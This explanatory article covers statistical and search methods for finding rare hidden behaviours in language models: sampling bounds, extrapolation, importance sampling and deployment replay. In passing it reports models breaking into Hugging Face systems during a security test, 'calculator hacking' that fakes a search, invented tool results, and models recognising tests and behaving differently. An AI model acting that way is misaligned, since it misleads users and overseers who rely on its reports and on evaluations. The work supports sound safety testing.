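# Finding hidden behaviours in AI models: undirected sampling compared with guided search

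## What a hidden behaviour is and the four ways of searching for one

A hidden behaviour is something an AI model does only on rare inputs, or only in rare outputs, so ordinary testing seldom shows it. Some are merely odd. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from China that anyone can download, replied in Russian to an English question about throwing one passenger off a sinking lifeboat. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) lists that reply among more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six openly available models, and offers no good explanation for it. Other patterns it lists are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

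Developers look for such behaviours before release because a released model receives far more inputs than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily use of deployed models at billions. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly be missed by a test of 1,000, but will occur about a thousand times in a billion. Sometimes one failure is enough to do damage. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

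### Tokens, probabilities and what a tester can see

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a reply, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different replies.

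The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, which can be any real number. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. In the example the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The program divides the logits by a number called the sampling temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the top token, so each prompt has one fixed reply.

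Temperature matters a good deal when searching for rare outputs. Each odd token is improbable, but Jurafsky and Martin note that there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. Lowering the temperature makes these tokens less likely, so a failure rate measured at one temperature may be quite wrong for another.

A neural network computes the logits. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Each unit of the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function, as Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* explains. Bau Lab's *Understanding Transformer Internals* describes the whole computation as a grid, with a list of activations for every token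 at every layer.

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number a quantity depends on, giving the rate at which the quantity would change if that number changed slightly. In training, the quantity is the prediction error and the numbers are the model's weights. A gradient-guided search keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient can only estimate the effect of swapping one for another. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses it to approximate how much the logit of a chosen output token would rise if a different token were at a given position in the prompt.

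Testers can compute gradients only if they have enough access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. White-box access adds activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between them and may include, for example, the log probabilities of tokens. Anyone with the hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model, but access to a closed model depends on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

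### The search problem

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, state the problem with three ingredients. The input distribution D is the stated source of the test inputs, for instance a log of user prompts. The target model M is the model under examination. The judge C is a rule that looks at an output and returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is

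Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

A hit is an input and output pair for which the judge returns 1, and the probability of a hit is the hit rate. The obvious way to measure the hit rate is to draw n inputs and count the hits. If the true rate is well below 1/n, the count will almost always be zero, and we can't tell from that whether the rate is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

The judge can be very simple. Wu and Hilton check only whether the model's most likely next token is a particular token, and Xun and colleagues search the reply for a text pattern such as a profane word or a Chinese character. The judge can also be another language model, as in the buggy code example in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The tester shows the output to GPT-4, asks whether the code contains bugs, and counts a hit if the answer ends in "yes". This defines a vague notion like "buggy" precisely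 enough to count cases, but GPT-4's mistakes make the count less accurate.

The choice of D needs at least as much care, because a hit rate depends on both the model and the input distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for replies that are far too long or repeat themselves. The prompts were built from the vocabulary of a separate surrogate model, and the estimates changed substantially with the prompt distribution. The paper advises treating its figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as the rate at which users would see such replies. The same caution applies to any hit rate reported without its D.

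### Rare inputs and rare outputs

When a model samples its replies, both the choice of prompt and the choice of reply are random. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. The overall hit rate is the average of this probability over D, so very different sets of elicitation probabilities can give the same hit rate.

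Suppose two models each show a hidden behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 replies on average. Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing it on any prompt. Model B shows it every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A tester who can sample 100,000 replies could draw them from a few prompts or from many. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is as follows.

| How the tester spends 100,000 replies | Model A | Model B |
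|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1,000 replies to each | over 99.99% | about 1% |
| 100,000 prompts, one reply to each | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Resampling works on Model A because each new reply is a new chance to fail. On Model B the first reply to a prompt already settles the matter for that prompt, and the other 999 are wasted. Only new prompts help. Model B's behaviour has a trigger, a feature of the input that switches it on, and the tester has to come across that feature. (Planted behaviours, which researchers train into a model in order to test search methods, are often of this sort.)

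Looking at variance leads to the same conclusion. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test score into a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from the model's varying replies to the same prompt. Averaging over more replies shrinks only the second part. If a hit scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the total variance is about 0.0001 for both models, but it comes entirely from the replies in Model A and entirely from the prompts in Model B. When Wang compared pairs of models on common benchmarks, variation in replies was usually the larger part, so repeated sampling helps a lot on those benchmarks. They measure ordinary successes and failures, so this finding is no reason to expect the same for a behaviour with a rare trigger.

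Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities that were below 1% but not zero, including some that the model refused on most tries. In the *WeirdChat* catalogue, some behaviours appear in 1% of the replies to a prompt and others consistently. One number cannot describe this range, so Jones and colleagues use three measures. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one hit when each of n prompts gets one reply. For 10,000 prompts drawn at random, aggregate risk is about 63% for both models, but behaviour frequency with a threshold of one half is zero for Model A and 1 in 10,000 for Model B.

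Whether a behaviour appears can depend on the prompt and on the random sampling of the reply, and much of the research holds one of these fixed. Wu and Hilton, like Eshra and colleagues, always take the model's most likely token, so each prompt has only one reply and a behaviour can be rare only among prompts. Xun and colleagues fix the prompt and study how rare a behaviour is among the replies. A rate of 1 in 100,000 prompts is a different risk from a rate of 1 in 100,000 replies to the same prompt, so readers have to check which one a study reports.

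### Three goals that need different evidence

A tester may want a single example of the behaviour, which is enough to refute the claim that the model never does it, however strange the input. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars call the search for such an example falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure, where the example must also be plausible in use, and from estimating the probability of failure.

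Examples of the behaviour are not enough to estimate how often it occurs. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, moves away from D towards prompts that work. Eshra and colleagues point out that this shows where and how a model fails but no longer gives the probability of failure under D. If 50 of 100 tailored prompts succeed, the rate among ordinary users could still be one in a million. A rate can also be estimated without finding an example. ARC imagines a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. Finding an input that yields a particular code is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

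The remaining goal is to cover the different forms that the behaviour takes. Xun and colleagues give it an exact definition. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces a transcript y, and let S be the set of transcripts that show the behaviour. The aim is to sample from

p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S) for y in S, and zero for everything else.

This distribution is the model's own, restricted to hits and rescaled so that it adds up to one. A program that returned the same profane sentence every time would have a hit rate of 100% but would reveal almost nothing about how the model swears. Xun and colleagues therefore score coverage, which is how well a sampler reaches the hits that the target model produces, separately from realism, which is whether it avoids hits that the target model would hardly ever produce. Programs built for falsification tend to do badly on coverage. *Failure Probability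 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they often converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

Plain sampling from D serves all three goals, since its hits are genuine, their share estimates the rate, and they appear in their natural proportions. But each hit takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the hit rate. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts so that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would yield about 500 hits. This was feasible only because they used a very small model and cut its replies off at 50 tokens.

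### Four families of search

Guided search tries to reduce the work of searching by using earlier results, or the model's internals, to choose what to try next. It works best with a graded signal, a score that rises as an input comes closer to triggering the behaviour. In a search for aircraft collisions, the distance between two aircraft can be the score, because a near miss is closer to a collision than a wide pass. Such scores are less common for language. Xun and colleagues observe that a response either contains a slur or does not, and that someone has to design a graded signal carefully for each behaviour. The elicitation probability can be used as a graded signal because it varies smoothly even when each reply is scored only yes or no, but measuring it when it is small requires many replies or access to token probabilities.

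Undirected sampling draws prompts from a fixed distribution, or draws many replies to a fixed prompt, and passes every output to the judge. Earlier results never affect the next draw, and the method requires only black-box access to the model.

In search by prompting a language model, a second model receives a description of the behaviour, writes test prompts, reads the target model's replies and revises the prompts. It needs only black-box access to the target model.

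Gradient-guided search starts from a string of tokens, computes the derivative of a score with respect to that string, and uses it to choose token swaps that are likely to improve the score. This requires white-box access, at least to the model it runs on.

Reinforcement learning trains the searcher, a language model that writes prompts. A program scores the target model's replies, and training adjusts the searcher's weights so that prompts like the successful ones become more likely. The tester must be able to train the searcher but can treat the target model as a black box.

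The boundaries between these families are not sharp. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 test queries from a fixed instruction, each independently of the others. This was undirected sampling from a distribution that a language model supplied, because no reply influenced a later query. If the replies had been fed back to the model writing the queries, it would have been guided search.

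## Sampling without guidance, and what can be inferred from it

Suppose a tester draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each and finds no hit. How tightly this limits the hit rate p is a matter of simple arithmetic. One draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. A behaviour with a hit rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 draws.

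The same equation gives an upper bound on p. After n draws without a hit, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one hit in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

If 10,000 draws produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate p is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The test gives no reason to expect that many failures, but it can't rule them out. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 3 million draws with no failures.

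Common test sets are far smaller. AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it still allows a failure rate of 0.57%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a score should change our beliefs about the failure rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and both are equally likely before the test. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate drops only from 50% to 44%. If the two candidates are 1% and 0.5%, it drops to 7%. A clean result is thus good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the other is half that, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger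 benchmarks.

All these figures assume independent draws from D. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so 10,000 prompts written from 100 templates may be worth much closer to 100 draws than to 10,000.

### When the judge misses hits

The bound also assumes that the judge flags every hit. If it flags only a share s of them, the rate of flagged outputs is sp, so n clean draws bound sp by 3/n and p by 3/(sn). If the judge flags half the hits, 10,000 clean draws are consistent with up to 600 failures a day at a million daily uses. If it flags a tenth, they are consistent with up to 3,000. If the judge cannot detect the form the behaviour takes, clean draws give no bound. Measuring s requires a collection of known hits, which is hard to get for a rare behaviour.

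Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is safe. Reviewers should first ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

The definition of a hit can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by its number of uses to get the expected number of failures under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful replies, the next adds failures to refuse, and the widest also adds gibberish. On 90 shared prompts, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of its replies.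 Over a million such queries, counting gibberish would add about 61,000 failures to GPT-OSS's total and almost nothing to Gemma's.

### The Good-Turing estimate of what remains unseen

The rule of three applies to a behaviour that the tester has already defined. An auditor who reads outputs for misbehaviour of any kind also wants to know how much has not yet turned up. Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Their estimate of the missing mass is

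U/n,

where n is the number of draws and U is the number of kinds of item that appeared exactly once. The 2012 paper counts only "interesting" items, which suits an audit, where ordinary replies are of no interest.

For example, an auditor reads 10,000 replies and sorts the misbehaviour in them into 40 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 12/10,000, so there is about a 0.12% chance that the next reply shows a kind of misbehaviour the auditor has not seen.

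A kind with probability q goes unseen with probability (1 − q)^n, so it adds q(1 − q)^n to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1), so it adds q(1 − q)^(n−1) to the expected value of U/n. The two amounts differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is close to 1 for rare kinds, which is why the method works. The estimate is slightly too high on average, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

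The missing mass in the example almost certainly consists of many rare kinds, because a single kind with a probability of 0.12% would have appeared about 12 times in 10,000 replies. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the unseen kinds are. It also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the replies, since narrower categories produce more kinds that appear only once.

The estimate is also not an upper limit. If the auditor finds no misbehaviour, U and the estimate are both zero, so the 3/n bound is the safer figure to report. General guarantees are loose at this scale. According to a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n). With 10,000 draws and a probability of 5%, ε is 1.7 percentage points, about 14 times the estimate in the example.

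### Many replies to the same request

Most safety tests take one reply to each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this misses. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). For each request, they first generated one greedy reply, always picking the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

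| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed. With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 replies per request, Llama gave harmful replies to more. A developer choosing between them after a quick test could have picked the model that fails on more requests under heavy use.

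The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the right-hand column is the share of requests that drew at least one reply judged harmful, not the share of replies that were harmful. For most of these requests, the probability of a harmful reply was small but not zero, as with Model A in the previous section, where every prompt carries a small risk. With so many replies per request, even a judge that rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one will add some requests to the count.

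Greedy replies are a poor guide to such risks because they show only one of the model's possible replies to each prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model failed in about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0, and that the rate rose steadily with temperature. A few extra replies can help show whether a model usually answers a prompt safely. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict over 20 replies to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies agreed with it 95% of the time. But a prompt that draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries has a safe majority almost every time, so three replies are far too few to detect rare behaviours.

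Sampling many replies to one wording of a request can also miss harmful replies that are much more likely under other wordings. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning, and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version with a method that needs fewer samples. The estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. None of the rewordings was meant as an attack. A tester therefore has to sample wordings as well as replies, and has to decide where the wordings should come from.

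### Where the test inputs come from

Logged traffic is the natural choice for predicting what users will see, because it contains requests that no test author would think of, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. However, developers keep most of it private. It also records how people used an earlier model, and a new feature or a new group of users can make it out of date. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats.

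Synthetic prompts let the tester concentrate on one area. To test for power-seeking and similar behaviour, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives to a model. The prompts covered every combination of 21 fields of work, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples, with 35 prompts for each combination. This method covers many situations quickly, but nobody knows how often each one would arise in practice.

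Random tokens give the tester the most exact control over the distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues draw a short list of random numbers from a normal distribution, use a fixed formula to convert it into a point for each position in the prompt, and fill each position with the token nearest that point. Anyone can reproduce the distribution and test different models on it. However, the prompts are unrealistic, because few users type anything like them.

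### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well logged traffic predicts a new model's behaviour. The team samples messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and removes everything after each message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and judge models count the known kinds. After release, the team runs the same judges on real traffic and compares the rates.

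The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which included forbidden content, such as help with violence, and dishonest actions, such as inventing a tool's results. The team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after that model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

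OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction in 84% of cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content. Where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods on such changes, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test was right in 7.

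A forecast that took much less compute did about as well overall. It assumed that each behaviour's rate would be the same for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2, and the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation is therefore mainly useful for warning of changes, which are what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

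The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which removed any difference in the conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

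Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for models to recognise. This matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations.

The method also works with public data, though less well. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. That may be accurate enough for an outside auditor who wants to know which misbehaviours are common and which are rare.

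OpenAI states that these experiments cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Samples from the earlier releases had about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour at that rate would appear about once in each sample, and one that occurs once in 10 million would most likely not appear.

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be in GPT-5.4's real traffic without the audit finding it. They assumed that the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the upper limit for each kind is 0.0029% at 95% confidence. The rule of three would give 0.0004%, but it assumes that the auditor notices a single case. At a million replies a day, each unnoticed kind could occur almost 29 times a day under the 0.0029% limit. That limit holds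 only if the audit is as sensitive as assumed, and the evidence for that is one successful detection of a fairly common behaviour.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small sample

Jones and colleagues try to get past this limit by extrapolation. Even when a test produces no hits, some queries may have come closer than others. The elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to a query is a hit, measures how close each query came. If the highest elicitation probability grows regularly with the number of queries sampled, a tester can extend the pattern to a much larger number of queries.

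The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, Jones and colleagues expect a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast for n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives the level that about one query in n should exceed.

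Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same fraction. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. Log p has gone from -6 to -4, so the fraction is two thirds. Two thirds of -4 is -2.67, so the forecast for one query in 10,000 is 10^-2.67, or about 0.2%. For one in 100,000 it is about 1.7%, and for one in a million about 6.5%. A sample in which no query had a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour could therefore be used to predict that some queries in a larger set would elicit it fairly often.

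Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. The Gumbel family, one of the three, has a tail of this shape. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel with an analogy to training language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Taking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. These arguments motivate the method but don't prove that it works, so the case for it rests on how well it forecasts.

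The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of this test, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling replies. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high for a developer deciding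 on a release.

Measuring the probability of one fixed answer misses the many other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When the larger set contained a query with an elicitation probability above one half but the sample did not, the method predicted that such a query would appear 75% of the time.

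The law should fail when the ten highest scores do not come from the part of the distribution that matters. The clearest case is Model B from the previous section, which fails every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A sample of 1,000 prompts will usually contain only zeros, so there is no line to fit. If ordinary prompts had small, varied elicitation probabilities, the tester could fit a line, but it would describe those prompts and would not predict the certain failure on the trigger. Forecasts also depend on which ten queries happened to score highest. They assume that future queries come from the same distribution, although attackers adapt and users find new purposes. The experiments went at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

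### What only undirected sampling provides

An undirected sample gives an unbiased estimate of the hit rate, p. Over many repeated tests, the average share of hits equals p, however small p is, although any one small test may well find none. A guided search moves away from D, so its share of hits does not estimate p unless the tester knows exactly how the search changed the distribution and reweights the results. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisers can find cases too rare to come up in use, and can miss real problems by searching in the wrong place.

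Undirected sampling can also show behaviours that nobody thought to look for. A guided search optimises a score that someone has to choose beforehand, whereas a random sample of conversations can be collected first and examined for anything odd afterwards. One example is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of that model, the audit picked out the behaviour even though it was not on the list of things to check.

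The examination needs a judge that can recognise a problem without being given a description of it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models read logged ChatGPT conversations and explain what had gone wrong. One assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, which would have looked harmless in any single reply. Another wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only certain cells. The judges concentrated on conversations in which the user's mood got worse, so the search was partly guided. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models, but focusing on them would tend to miss misbehaviour that users did not notice or mind. In a separate test with labels from human experts, GPT-5 was better at finding real problems without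 false alarms than the older o3, which was better than o1. Conversations that an earlier judge passed as clean may therefore be worth reading again with a stronger one.

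## Estimating rates too small to sample

A guided search can also produce an estimate of the hit rate, provided the tester can calculate how much more often the search tries each input than sampling from D would. The standard method is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution that makes hits more common than they are under D, then weights each hit to correct for the difference in how often the two distributions produce that input.

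Write D(x) for the probability of input x under D, q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The hit rate p is the sum of D(x)h(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, so

p = Σ D(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The last sum is the average value of [D(x)/q(x)] h(x) when x is drawn from q. To estimate it, the tester draws n inputs from q, adds up the weights D(x)/q(x) of the hits, and divides by n. A hit that is 1,000 times more likely under q than under D has a weight of 1/1,000. The average result over many repeated tests approaches p, as it does with plain sampling.

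### What a good proposal saves and a bad one hides

Suppose the true rate p is 1 in a million and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, meaning that the standard deviation of the estimate is a tenth of the true rate. With plain sampling, the relative error after n draws is about 1/√(np). It falls to 10% when np, the expected number of hits, is 100, which takes about 10^8 draws.

Suppose that 10% of the draws from q are hits, and that q keeps the hits in their natural proportions. Every hit then has the same weight, 10^-6 / 0.1 = 10^-5, so the estimate varies only with the number of hits. Its relative error is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or 3/√n, which reaches 10% at n = 900. The tester expects 90 hits in those 900 draws, which gives an estimate of 90 × 10^-5 / 900 = 10^-6, the true rate. Direct sampling would need more than 100,000 times as many draws to reach the same relative error.

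The best possible proposal produces only hits, in their natural proportions. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly p, so one draw would be enough to determine p. Xun and colleagues want to sample from this same distribution to see all the forms a behaviour takes, but in general nobody can sample from it directly.

Real proposals favour some failures over others, and the estimate can then be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose q produces 40% of the failures (by their probability under D) easily and gives the other 60% a probability of zero. The estimate will settle at 0.4 in a million, less than half the true rate, however many inputs the tester draws. If q instead gives the neglected failures a total probability of 1 in 100,000, the estimate is unbiased, but more than 99% of tests with 900 draws will contain none of these failures and will still give about 0.4 in a million.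 In the remaining tests, a single neglected failure with a weight of 0.06 pushes the estimate to about 67 times the true rate.

Angell and colleagues avoid probabilities of zero by mixing some of the original distribution into the proposal. That removes the bias, but failures that the rest of the proposal rarely or never produces can remain about as hard to find as before.

The method also requires the ratio D(x)/q(x). Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if the tester can compute this ratio. Often the tester can't. For example, a log of user conversations provides samples from D, but no formula for the probability of a conversation outside the log.

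### The set-up of Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton compared plain sampling with four other estimators on models small enough that the true rates could be measured. They used three transformers, the standard type of language model, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They counted a hit when the model's most likely next token was a particular target token.

Wu and Hilton chose eight input distributions of 21 to 34 tokens. Some imitate code or strings of hexadecimal digits, some consist of random English or Spanish words, and one follows the pattern "A for American R for Return". Each token is independent of the others in all eight, so the probability of an input, D(x), is the product of its token probabilities. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and held back the other four until the methods were final. The results were similar on both halves.

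To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5. For the hexadecimal distribution, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so the researchers used them all. Each estimator had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling will more often than not miss even the most common of these tokens.

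### Two samplers that follow gradients

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS, changes the probability of each token separately. For position i in the prompt, it uses

q_i(x) ∝ D_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The score s_i(x) is the average gradient of the target token's logit with respect to token x at that position, so it approximates how much that token raises the logit. T is a temperature that sets how strongly the scores count. A low T favours high-scoring tokens more, at the price of moving further from D.

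The scores define q, but they are computed from gradients on inputs drawn from q, so ITGIS updates them iteratively. It starts with all scores at zero, which means the first batch of 256 inputs comes from D. It computes the gradients on that batch, updates the scores, draws the next batch from the new q, and continues for 256 batches. The scores are a running average that gives recent batches more weight. Each batch yields an importance sampling estimate, and the final estimate is their average.

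Scoring each token separately misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. No token at either position raises or lowers the logit by itself, so the scores give little guidance.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, scores the whole prompt instead, with

q(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T),

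where M_t(x) is the target token's logit on input x. It isn't possible to draw from this q one token at a time, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of prompts. At each step it does the following.

1. It picks a random position in the current prompt.
2. It computes the gradient of the target logit at that position and draws a replacement token, favouring tokens that are common under D and that the gradient marks as helpful.
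3. It runs the model on the changed prompt and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance probability is set so that in the long run the walk visits each prompt in proportion to q(x).

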